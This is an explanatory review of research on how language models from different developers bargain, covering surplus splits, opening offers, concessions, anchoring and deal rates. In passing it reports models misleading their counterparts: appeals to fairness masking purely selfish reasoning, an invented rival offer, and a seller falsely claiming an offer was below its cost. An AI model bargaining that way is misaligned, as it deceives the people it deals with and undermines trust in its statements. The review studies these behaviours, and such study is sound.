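The discount factors in the prompt had a larger effect than swapping roles or changing tiers. In the matches between flagships, buyers took 80.6% when they were more patient (a discount factor of 0.9 against the seller's 0.4) and 46.1% when the seller was more patient, a difference of about 35 points. In the OpenAI matches, the shares were about 67% and 26%, about 40 points apart.

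The models moved in the direction that theory predicts, but not as far. These are the self-play averages for all nine models, set beside the equilibrium:

| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Buyer's share | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 51.5% | 51% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 51.3% | 25% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 40.2% | 13% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 70.9% | 91% |

Cutting the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share barely changed. The models responded to a large gap in patience but barely to a moderate one. Going first also made little difference. Buyers took 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't, even though the prompt stated that the proposer gets the larger share.

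In Liang and Xu's calculation, patience, tier, demand and first proposer together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation and tier for 8%. The 90% figure doesn't show that patience matters more than the developer, because the calculation left the developer out. In self-play, the buyer's share varied by 31 points with patience, nearly the same as the 30-point gap between the OpenAI and Alibaba averages.

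Liang and Xu tested whether a user earns more by misstating their discount factor in the prompt, with the opponent's factor fixed at 0.9. When the user's true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, if the prompt gave the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better if the prompt gave a lower, less patient factor. GPT-4o-mini gained $278 per negotiation this way and GPT-5-mini gained $234, after subtracting the cost of delay. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt gave 0.9.

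The opponent also saw the misstated number, so the setting could change both sides' behavior. These gains are probably overestimates, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results and did not test it on new negotiations. They also did not let both users choose a setting at once, as two real companies would.

### Loss-making deals follow capability

Capability mattered far more for avoiding losses. The prompt prohibited deals in which either side lost money, but in self-play they made up 19.2% of the baseline models' deals, 0.6% of the mid-tier models' and none of the flagships'.

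Two non-reasoning models account for nearly all of the losses. GPT-4o-mini made a loss-making deal 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20.0%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only reasoning model in the baseline tier, did so 2.9% of the time. Liang and Xu note that the two models without reasoning are also the oldest, so their lack of reasoning may not be the cause.

Buyers lost money more often than sellers (5.1% of deals versus 1.4%), probably because a buyer's profit is harder to calculate. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left "a small profit margin". Its expected revenue was $2,161, so it stood to lose $239. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that the price covered its costs, which were $1,350.

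The stronger models also came closer to the best quantity. Flagships realized 98.9% of the possible surplus, mid-tier models 96.4% and baselines 91.0%. Flagships took more rounds, however, and their advantage disappeared after discounting for delay, which left the three tiers almost level at 65%, 68% and 65%.

### With the messages removed

Liang and Xu repeated the self-play experiment but let the models only make numerical offers and accept or reject them. If the differences between developers came mainly from how persuasively their models wrote, those differences should have disappeared. The table compares this test with other versions of the experiment. Its first two rows show simple averages of each developer's three models.

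| Version | OpenAI | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 39.9% | 49.9% | 70.3% |
| Numbers only | 52.0% | 45.9% | 67.1% |
| Both discount factors 0.9 | 32.4% | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| No discount factors in the prompt | 40.2% | 48.6% | 72.7% |
| Resale price of $120 | 52.7% | not tested | not tested |

Alibaba's buyers kept the largest share in every version that included them, so persuasive language can't be the whole explanation. But without messages, OpenAI's average rose above Google's in Liang and Xu's figures for the individual models, which contradicts their claim that the order of the three developers survives. GPT-4o-mini's buyers went from 39.8% to 64.1% and GPT-5-mini's from 41.9% to 51.3%, while buyers using the two Gemini-3 models lost about 4 to 5 points. The original order survives only among the flagships, at 40.5% for OpenAI, 50.2% for Google and 91.0% for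 Alibaba.

OpenAI's average also rose above 50% when the resale price doubled to $120. GPT-5.2's average barely changed, so most of the increase came from GPT-4o-mini. Each model's average counts a buyer's share as negative when it overpays and loses money, which GPT-4o-mini did in about a third of its deals as buyer. Its 39.8% in the main experiment was therefore already partly a result of bad arithmetic, and the close agreement among OpenAI's three models looks more like a coincidence than a shared bargaining style.

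### Developer or individual model?

In the five-model tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, by contrast, knowing whether a model was the stronger one in its developer's range was more useful than knowing the developer. As buyers, Google's two models were about 20 points apart, while o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, from different developers, were only 2 points apart.

Liang and Xu did not test developer against capability directly, for example by matching a flagship from one developer with a baseline model from another. They argue that Qwen3-Max's losses show a developer's profile overriding capability. But Qwen3-Max, though Alibaba's flagship, might have been the weakest of the three. Its record as a buyer is better evidence for their view, because a generally weaker model should do worse in both roles, and Qwen3-Max was the best buyer but the worst seller.

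That shows a distinctive profile for Qwen3-Max, but not necessarily for Alibaba, because only one model from each company took part in the matches between developers. The evidence about model families comes from self-play, which can't separate firm buying from soft selling. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that Liang and Xu added later, gave its buyers 63.1%, so all three Qwen3 models clearly favored buyers. The older Qwen2.5-14B hardly did, which suggests that the profile may depend on the model generation as much as on the company.

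In a broader study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 simple games. In games where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. But developers' styles also changed quickly. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among the smallest OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash line.

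Cooperation was also a poor predictor of how models bargained. When models played one another, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, and the more cooperative models did not demand less. Affonso tested the newest models only against programmed opponents and ran each combination once, so the figures for individual models are rough.

Liang and Xu did not include Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama or xAI's Grok. Zhang and colleagues tested models from some of these developers against a programmed counterpart. Among models that closed at least 97% of the possible deals, Claude Opus 4.6 captured the most surplus, 69.4%, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro the least, 52.2%. Comparing one model from each developer can't separate the developer's influence from the model's capability.

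The cause of the profiles is also unknown. Liang and Xu say it could be training data, the criteria for rewarding answers, safety training or the guidelines for human raters. They rule out the idea that training models to please people makes all of them generous to buyers, because OpenAI's models favored sellers in the main experiment.

The prompt may also have contributed. Buyers saw a heading about "your private advantage" and sellers saw one about "your information disadvantage", which might lead a model to concede more as a seller. All nine models received the same headings, so the wording alone can't explain why they differed, but some may have been more sensitive to it than others. Liang and Xu did not test a version without the headings. They write that researchers looking for a cause in training would have to start from one base model and vary only the later stages of its training.

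## Do models from different developers open and concede in the same way?

Models from different developers use similar tactics, but they differ in how far their opening offers are from their limits and how firmly they hold their positions. Models from the same developer can differ just as much, as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

### Measuring a haggling style

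Bergemann and colleagues measure a seller's opening by dividing its first price by its limit. They measure a buyer's opening by how far its first bid is below the seller's asking price, as a percentage of that price. For example, a bid of $108 is 40% below an asking price of $180. The buyer's figure depends partly on the seller, since the same bid would be only 10% below an asking price of $120.

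The concession rate is the share of the gap between its current offer and its limit that a side gives up in one round. For a seller with limit *s* that lowers its price from *p* to *q*, the rate is (*p* − *q*) / (*p* − *s*). For a buyer with limit *b* that raises its bid from *p* to *q*, it is (*q* − *p*) / (*b* − *p*). A negative rate means that a side's new offer is worse for the other side than its last one. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that small models such as GPT-4o-mini, when buying, sometimes bid less than they had already offered.

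The last measure is the number of rounds before a negotiation ends, up to the tournament's maximum of ten. The table gives each model's averages on the listings where a good deal was possible. The concession rates cover only negotiations that closed.

| Model | Seller's first price ÷ limit | Buyer's first cut | Seller's concession rate | Buyer's concession rate | Rounds as seller | Rounds as buyer |
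|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 39% | 55% | 47% | 6.86 | 6.50 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.06 | 40% | 43% | 51% | 7.06 | 7.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 36% | 52% | 53% | 6.08 | 6.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.14 | 37% | 54% | 67% | 6.02 | 5.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 34% | 50% | 52% | 5.98 | 6.65 |

These figures show no clear pattern by developer. GPT-4.1 resembles DeepSeek-V3 more than it resembles o3, with concession rates within 2 points of DeepSeek's in both roles. Google's two models opened alike as sellers, but Flash then conceded faster, by 11 points per round as a seller and 16 as a buyer.

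Four of the five sellers opened at almost the same multiple, possibly because they all had the same price records. For the Dyson hair dryer, the highest past price was between 1.3 and 2 times the seller's limit. For Craigslist items, it averaged about 2.7 times the limit. A seller that took its first price from near the top of the record would therefore open at roughly twice its limit, even without a bargaining strategy. Every model was also prompted to open aggressively. o3 probably opened above the recorded prices, which would make its opening the most distinctive in the table.

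### How a high opening and a fast concession combine

With a limit of $100, a seller that bargains like o3 would open at $304 and give up 55% of its remaining room each round. A seller with the same limit that bargains much like Gemini-2.5-Pro would open at $210 and give up 43%.

| Seller | First price | After one concession | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens high, concedes fast | $304 | $192 | $141 | $119 |
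| Opens lower, concedes slowly | $210 | $163 | $136 | $120 |

The seller that opens high cuts its price by $112 in its first concession, while the other seller cuts by $47, but the high opener still asks $29 more. After three concessions, the two prices are almost the same. If real matches followed this pattern, the high opening would cost an impatient buyer a lot and a patient one very little. This fits o3's results, since o3 took its largest share from Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest.

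The example also shows that a seller with a high concession rate isn't necessarily a soft bargainer. To reach a price of $150, the seller that opened at $304 has to give up 75% of its room, while the one that opened at $210 has to give up 55%. A seller that opens very high has to concede quickly to close the sale.

Among the tournament's buyers, models that conceded more slowly took more surplus, without exception. This pattern didn't hold among sellers, where o3 conceded fastest and Gemini-2.5-Pro slowest, yet these two took the largest shares. Bergemann and colleagues partly attribute Flash's poor results as a buyer to unaggressive bids, but its first cut of 37% was the median of the five, and it differed from the other buyers mainly in its concession rate.

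### First offers from three flagships

The flagships in Liang and Xu's supply-contract study differed more visibly in their openings. Gemini-3-Pro's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. In its private reasoning, it discussed which side would lose less by waiting, and it typically proposed close to the best quantity, 80 units, at 4% to 6% above the seller's cost. (At that price, a high-demand buyer would keep 93% to 96% of the surplus, so the two ranges can't describe exactly the same offers.) GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. Qwen3-Max wrote little reasoning, and as a seller it mostly answered with its cost plus a margin. This pricing ignores the product's value to the buyer, who could resell each $30 unit for $60.

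Qwen3-Max got the worst prices of the three flagships as a seller but barely conceded, probably because it started near cost and had little left to give up. It sold to the other two in only 2.2 to 2.4 rounds, while GPT-5.2 took 4.1 rounds to sell to it and Gemini-3-Pro took 4.7. GPT-5.2 made the largest concessions of any seller.

As buyers, the models also differed in how they responded to a stronger position. Gemini-3-Pro conceded $7.60 per unit when the seller was more patient but only $2.10 when Gemini-3-Pro was more patient. Qwen3-Max conceded between $5.50 and $6.70 regardless of the discount factors.

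The number of rounds followed the individual model more than the developer. These are the averages when each model played itself:

| Developer | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 2.68 | GPT-5-mini: 2.43 | GPT-4o-mini: 3.40 |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 3.31 | Gemini-3-Flash: 3.11 | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 2.45 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 3.75 | Qwen3-32B: 3.26 | Qwen2.5-14B: 2.48 |

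The three developers' averages differ by at most about a third of a round, while models from the same developer differ by 0.9 to 1.3 rounds. These counts are much lower than the tournament's, but the two studies can't be compared directly because Liang and Xu penalized delay.

The models bargained for longer when delay carried no penalty. Negotiations averaged 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 4.02 rounds when the prompt omitted the factors. Google's models took about one extra round, OpenAI's about half a round and Alibaba's about a quarter.

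### Does a high first price raise the final one?

Psychologists call the influence of a first number on later judgments the anchoring effect. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Galinsky and Mussweiler in which first offers predicted human negotiators' final prices. The tournament's results and the link between opening and final payments in Liang and Xu's contracts are consistent with this effect, but both are only correlations.

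Experiments that change the opening but keep the models the same give better evidence. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) ran each of 50 negotiations between two copies of GPT-4o twice, once with an ordinary seller and once with a seller that set a high anchor. The anchor raised the agreed price. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. The ordinary seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while the anchoring seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. In 32 of the 50 cases, the buyer's satisfaction was higher with the anchor, even though the buyer generally paid more.

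Anchors don't affect all models equally. When the experimenters kept the seller's anchor the same and replaced the GPT-4o buyer with o1, a reasoning model, the price fell in 35 of the 50 negotiations. OpenAI made both buyer models, so the difference can't be between developers.

A buyer can also gain by naming the first price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, models bargained over a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer opened than when the seller did. This supports the suspicion that sellers in the tournament benefited from always going first. But going first made little difference in the supply-contract study, perhaps because both sides already knew the production cost and resale price and so needed the first offer less as a guide.

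*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) changed the way two models think before they reply. Their opening bids fell by 3.74 percentage points of the list price. They then raised their bids by 1.78 points more than before, but still paid 1.95 points less. On a $1,000 item, the opening bid would be about $37 lower and the final price about $20 lower, so roughly half of the initial reduction remained in the final price. This is weaker evidence for anchoring than changing only the first price would provide, because a new way of thinking may also affect the later rounds.

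None of these experiments set how fast a model concedes. Slow concessions plausibly earn a buyer a larger share, but the evidence is still the correlation among the tournament's five buyers.

### Do models bargain harder when they have the upper hand?

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models ask for more when the other side is desperate, as a skilled negotiator does, and concluded that they hold extreme positions whatever their leverage. It tested only four small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, each playing against itself. The results therefore can't be used to compare developers, but they show how much one developer's models can differ.

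The models bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, so an even split meant a price of $230,000. Each model took part in 100 negotiations. Shah and colleagues compared these negotiations with records of people bargaining over the same house in an earlier study.

To describe how offers move, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

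*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. Tanh climbs from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve can therefore describe a bargainer who holds firm, gives way and then holds firm again, which older one-parameter formulas cannot do. The size of *a* sets how fast the offers move, *b* is half the distance they cover, *c* sets when they move fastest and *d* is the offer halfway along the curve.

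Shah and colleagues' anchor, *d*, can't be a first offer, although they sometimes describe it as one. Human buyers had an anchor of $230,500 and human sellers had one of $229,500. If those were first offers, the buyers would have bid more than the sellers asked. The anchors are therefore not comparable with the opening prices in the tournament.

They derive two indices from the curve. Burstiness measures how fast a side concedes at its fastest. It is *a* times *b*, after rescaling the size of each to run from 0 to 1 across all negotiations. The Concession-Rigidity Index measures how briefly the fast stretch lasts:

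index = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

*T* is the number of rounds, and 1.32 / |*a*| is the length of the fast stretch, measured between the two points where the curve bends most sharply. In a six-round negotiation with *a* = 1, the fast stretch lasts 1.32 rounds and the index is 0.78. With *a* = 0.3, it lasts 4.4 rounds and the index is 0.27. An index near 1 means one short burst of concessions, and an index near 0 means steady concessions throughout.

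| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's burstiness | Seller's burstiness | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

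The model sellers conceded at about the same pace as human sellers. The model buyers raised their offers in small, steady steps, while human buyers kept their offers unchanged and then raised them sharply. People split the surplus evenly, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at the seller's limit, which left the seller with none of the surplus. Some model sellers revealed their limit early, against their instructions. Allowing only numerical offers changed the median prices by at most $500.

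All four models' buyers had an anchor of $225,000, the best price a buyer could hope for. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain, but the models may have been following instructions, since the buyer prompts printed for a later part of the study name $225,000 as the target. The curve also deserves caution because the negotiations averaged only five or six turns, and a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any series that short.

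For the test of leverage, they wrote six scenarios that made one or both sides strong or weak. A strong seller had plenty of interest and no hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell during a recession "come what may". A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, while a weak one had young children, an impatient wife and no other leads. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompt also described the house and recent sales nearby:

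| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

The price should be higher when the seller is strong or the buyer is weak than when the reverse is true. GPT-4o-mini settled at the seller's limit in all six scenarios and GPT-4.1-nano at or near the buyer's limit, so neither responded to leverage. o4-mini's prices moved in the wrong direction, and its strong buyer paid the most it could. GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved in the right direction, but only by about $1,900 on average.

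The background information mattered more to GPT-4.1-mini than leverage did. Without the description and the nearby sales, it settled at $225,000 in every scenario, a drop of $5,000 to $8,800. As a buyer, GPT-4.1-nano had a higher rigidity index with strong leverage than with weak leverage when it had this information (0.71 versus 0.54), but a lower one when it didn't (0.24 versus 0.74).

These results suggest that four small models respond weakly to leverage, but the test was hard. The stories changed while both price limits stayed the same, so the models had no number from which to calculate what their advantage was worth. When Liang and Xu stated each side's patience as a number, their models' splits shifted in the direction theory predicts, though by less. Gemini-3-Pro's smaller concessions from a strong position also show that at least one larger model can use leverage. Shah and colleagues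 also claim that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from one company aren't enough to establish that.

### Familiar tactics in different proportions

Shah and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the tactic in each turn, and human reviewers then checked the labels and merged them into 12 categories. Anchoring followed by gradual concessions was the most common tactic for GPT-4.1-nano (50%) and GPT-4o-mini (34%), while people used it 18% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini relied more on building rapport and managing expectations. People most often listened and asked about the other side's needs (30%), which every model did less than 5% of the time. o4-mini invented a rival offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

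Appeals to fairness are common across developers too. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare each model's private reasoning with what it told its opponent. In 56.5% of turns, a model appealed to fairness in its message while reasoning only about its own gain.

| Developer | Fairness appeals with selfish reasoning, as buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Google | 63.2% | 72.5% |
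| Alibaba | 59.4% | 50.8% |

Models from all three developers used the tactic often, but Google's sellers used it almost twice as often as OpenAI's. Liang and Xu treat these labels as exploratory because no humans validated them, and a self-interested negotiator can appeal to fairness without lying. Outright bluffs about a final offer were rare, making up at most 1.2% of turns for any developer in either role.

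## When do models fail to agree, and does sharing a developer help?

Negotiating models sometimes miss deals that would benefit both sides. In a 2025 experiment, they usually missed fewer when both came from the same developer. This advantage does not appear in the five-model tournament of Bergemann and colleagues or in matches between newer models. Whether two models agree depends more on how each one bargains and on what information it has about the other side's limit.

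A model can fail by missing a deal or by accepting one at a loss, and avoiding one failure can cause the other. A seller that accepts almost any offer will rarely miss a sale but will sometimes sell below its limit. In the tournament, GPT-4.1 had nearly the highest deal rate of any seller but also accepted the most losses. The deal rates below cover only negotiations in which some price would have benefited both sides.

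### The evidence for a same-series advantage

The finding comes from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BargainArena, a set of haggling scenarios covering nine products, from cups to drones, in several types of market. Five models bargained with one another: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro and Gemini-1.5-Flash. All five are now several generations old. The seller always opened above the buyer's limit, so every sale required a concession. For one camera, the seller's cost was $400, the buyer's limit was $500 and the opening price was $550.

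GPT-4o closed more deals within OpenAI's series than with Google's models in four of five markets, and both Gemini models did better within their own series in every market. GPT-4o-mini was the exception. A separate comparison, in which all five models bought from Gemini-1.5-Pro, shows a similar pattern:

| Buyer | Deal rate, one product | Deal rate, several products |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 96.7% | 97.2% |
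| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.2% | 82.8% |

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, published in February 2026 by largely the same team, introduces AgoraBench, a successor to BargainArena. Its deal rates by market for the five older models are identical to BargainArena's, so they come from the same experiment. Its figures for one product and a Gemini-1.5-Pro seller are new, and they contradict the earlier ones. As buyers, Gemini-1.5-Pro reached a deal in 76.0% of negotiations, Gemini-1.5-Flash in 63.2%, GPT-4o-mini in 73.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo in 86.9%. Google's buyers therefore had no advantage with a Google seller in these results. The paper's main text also omits the earlier claim about models from the same series.

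AgoraBench also tested six newer models as buyers, each facing a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. They closed 96.4% of their single-product deals on average. The two weakest, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, closed 89.6% and 89.3%, so the other four must have closed almost all of theirs. One of those four was DeepSeek-V3.2 itself, which could therefore have closed only slightly more deals with its own copy than GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash did.

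### Compatible styles or easier sellers?

Oh and colleagues suggest that models with similar designs or training have more compatible negotiation styles, which makes each other's proposals easier to interpret and accept. For example, two models that both haggle for many rounds would rarely quit a negotiation with each other.

The pattern could also arise because some sellers are easier to deal with. If Google's sellers conceded more readily than OpenAI's, Google's buyers would close more deals within their own series even if style made no difference. But OpenAI's buyers would then close fewer deals within theirs, whereas GPT-4o usually closed more. Easier sellers can't explain the whole pattern, but they might explain why it was strongest for Gemini and why GPT-4o-mini didn't fit it.

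Two tests that Oh and colleagues did not run could show more directly whether style explains the advantage. Researchers could change GPT-4o's style without changing the model, by instructing it to open and concede as Gemini does, and check whether it then closes more deals with Gemini. They could also remove the messages and leave only the prices. If the advantage came from how the models word their proposals, it should then disappear.

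### Deal rates in the five-model tournament

The tournament is better suited to this question because all 25 pairings negotiated over the same 400 worthwhile listings. These are the deal rates:

| Buyer | from o3 | from Gemini-2.5-Pro | from GPT-4.1 | from Gemini-2.5-Flash | from DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98.8% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
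| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5% | 87.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 90.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.5% | 83.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 83.3% |

Averaging them by type of pairing gives:

| Pairing | All five models | OpenAI and Google only |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its copy | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Two models from one developer | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Models from different developers | 93.5% | 94.8% |

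The last column is the fairer comparison because it leaves out DeepSeek, which had only one model in the tournament and so never bargained with another model from the same developer. Without DeepSeek, every model buys and sells equally often in each type of pairing, so a weak negotiator like Flash lowers all three averages equally. In this column, two models from the same developer agreed slightly less often than models from different developers, although a gap that small could be chance.

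The higher deal rate between copies in the full tournament comes from DeepSeek, which closed 97.0% of its deals with its copy and 92.3% with the other models. Even so, as a buyer, DeepSeek closed a larger share of its deals with GPT-4.1 than with its own copy. The three flagship models that Liang and Xu matched across developers reached a deal in all 1,440 negotiations, so having different developers did not prevent agreement there either.

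### What makes agreement harder

Much of the variation in the tournament comes from Flash, which was the buyer in about 44% of the roughly 610 worthwhile deals missed across all 25 pairings. It did worst with Gemini-2.5-Pro, the seller that conceded most slowly. That seller closed 99.0% of its deals with o3, so slow concessions lost it sales mainly when the buyer was a poor match. But Flash did almost as badly with DeepSeek, which sold at the lowest prices, so a firm seller wasn't its only problem.

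A narrow zone of possible agreement leaves less room for a poorly judged bid. When Flash bought from GPT-4.1, it reached a deal in 78.8% of its negotiations in the two cheapest of five price tiers and 93.8% in the most expensive, where the zone was usually wider. The pattern did not hold when Flash bought from DeepSeek, with deals in 85.0% of negotiations in the cheapest tier and 78.8% in the most expensive.

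The market described in the prompt also affects agreement. These are the average deal rates of BargainArena's five buyers:

| Market | One product | Several products |
|---|---|---|
| Plain haggling | 78.4% | not tested |
| Deception allowed | 78.6% | 89.2% |
| Deception and a monopoly seller | 75.2% | 80.4% |
| Deception and payment by installments | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Deception and a seller with a bad reputation | 68.1% | 85.3% |

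A seller's bad reputation reduced agreement most when the buyer had no other product to choose. Describing the market as a monopoly in the prompt reduced agreement by 3 percentage points with one product and 9 with several, although every negotiation had only one seller. With several products, only the two Gemini buyers agreed less often under monopoly. Gemini-1.5-Pro's agreement rate fell from 93.6% to 66.7% and Gemini-1.5-Flash's from 87.6% to 65.0%, while the rates for OpenAI's three models did not fall.

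Figures from Oh and colleagues show that allowing deception raised deal rates by only 0.2 points over plain haggling when there was one product. They write that the rise was 10.6 points, but that is the difference between one product and several, with deception allowed in both cases.

### When models know each other's limits

Hidden limits can also prevent a deal, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem predicts. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested whether revealing them helps. They used ten recent models, four from OpenAI and two each from Google, Anthropic and xAI, in three games. In the main experiments, each model played only against copies of itself. The prompt revealed one of three amounts of information:

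| Game | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling over one price | Own limit | Also whether any price would benefit both | Both limits |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Own limit | Also how the buyers' and sellers' limits rank | Everyone's limits |
| Swapping goods | Own value for each good | Also how the other side ranks the goods | The other side's exact values |

In the haggling game, full information often led to more deals but less even ones. The researchers scored each deal's balance as four times the product of the two sides' shares of the surplus. An even split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.75 and no deal scores 0. When copies of GPT-5.1 could exchange four messages, full information raised their deal rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average balance score of their deals fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (about 94–6). With six messages,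 Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100% and its balance score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

The side that spoke first usually gained more, because it also made the last offer. The final message could only be an acceptance or a rejection, so in a two-message conversation the first side made the only offer. With full information, GPT-5.1's sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they went first and 0.4% when they went second. Longer conversations made the split more even for most models, but not for Grok 4.7.

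One missed deal, between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller, shows how a bluff can prevent agreement when price limits are hidden. The buyer would pay up to $26.60, and the seller would accept as little as $22.40. When the buyer offered $25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had just calculated a profit of $2.60 in its private reasoning. The buyer inferred that the seller's cost was probably above $25 and raised its offer to $26. The seller rejected this offer with the same false claim, although accepting would have earned it $3.60. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this one conversation doesn't establish that the false claim changed the outcome or that the model meant to deceive.

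### Why full information hurt the auctions

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, with no conversation and no second offer. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid was at least as high as its asking price, the pair traded at the price halfway between the two. Trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price.

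In an invented example, a buyer can pay at most $90 and a seller can accept as little as $30. If neither knows the other's limit, the buyer might bid $75 and the seller might ask $45, so they trade at the midpoint, $60. If both limits are known, the buyer might bid $40 because the seller could accept it, and the seller might ask $80 because the buyer could pay it. They then don't trade, and lose the $60 they could have gained between them.

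Results like this were common. Moving from coarse to full information reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models. The table shows the gains of five of them as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

With full information, all ten models asked for more as sellers, and all but Gemini 3.7 Flash bid less as buyers. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains for every model.

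The losses were worst where each possible trade was worth a lot, even though a wide zone is usually an advantage. A wide zone leaves room for both sides to demand too much, and in this auction they had no chance to correct their demands, whereas in haggling a model can lower its price after a rejection.

### Mixing models from different developers

Erdogan and colleagues also mixed models within a market. They ran every pairing of four models, one from each developer (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5), with roles swapped. In the auctions, one model played all three buyers and the other all three sellers. Full information reduced the total gains in all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. This included the three pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, although full information had helped that model when it traded with copies of itself.

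The next table shows the change from coarse to full information. The haggling columns use the balance score times 100, with no deal counted as 0, and the auction column uses the percentage of possible gains.

| Pairing | Haggling, small surplus | Haggling, large surplus | Auctions with valuable trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 | +59.9 | −25.4 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +38.1 | −13.3 | −17.9 |
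| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | +7.7 | −28.4 | −16.5 |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +64.1 | +5.2 | −15.0 |
| Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +74.4 | +1.7 | −5.2 |
| Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | +77.7 | +8.8 | −10.2 |

Knowing each other's limits helped every pairing when the surplus was small, because only a few prices work and models without that information can easily miss them. When the surplus was large, only the pairings with GPT-5.1 did worse. GPT-5.1 tended to demand more near the deadline. When it went first with full information, 70 of its 90 negotiations with the other models reached its last possible offer, and in 53 of those it asked for more than it had before.

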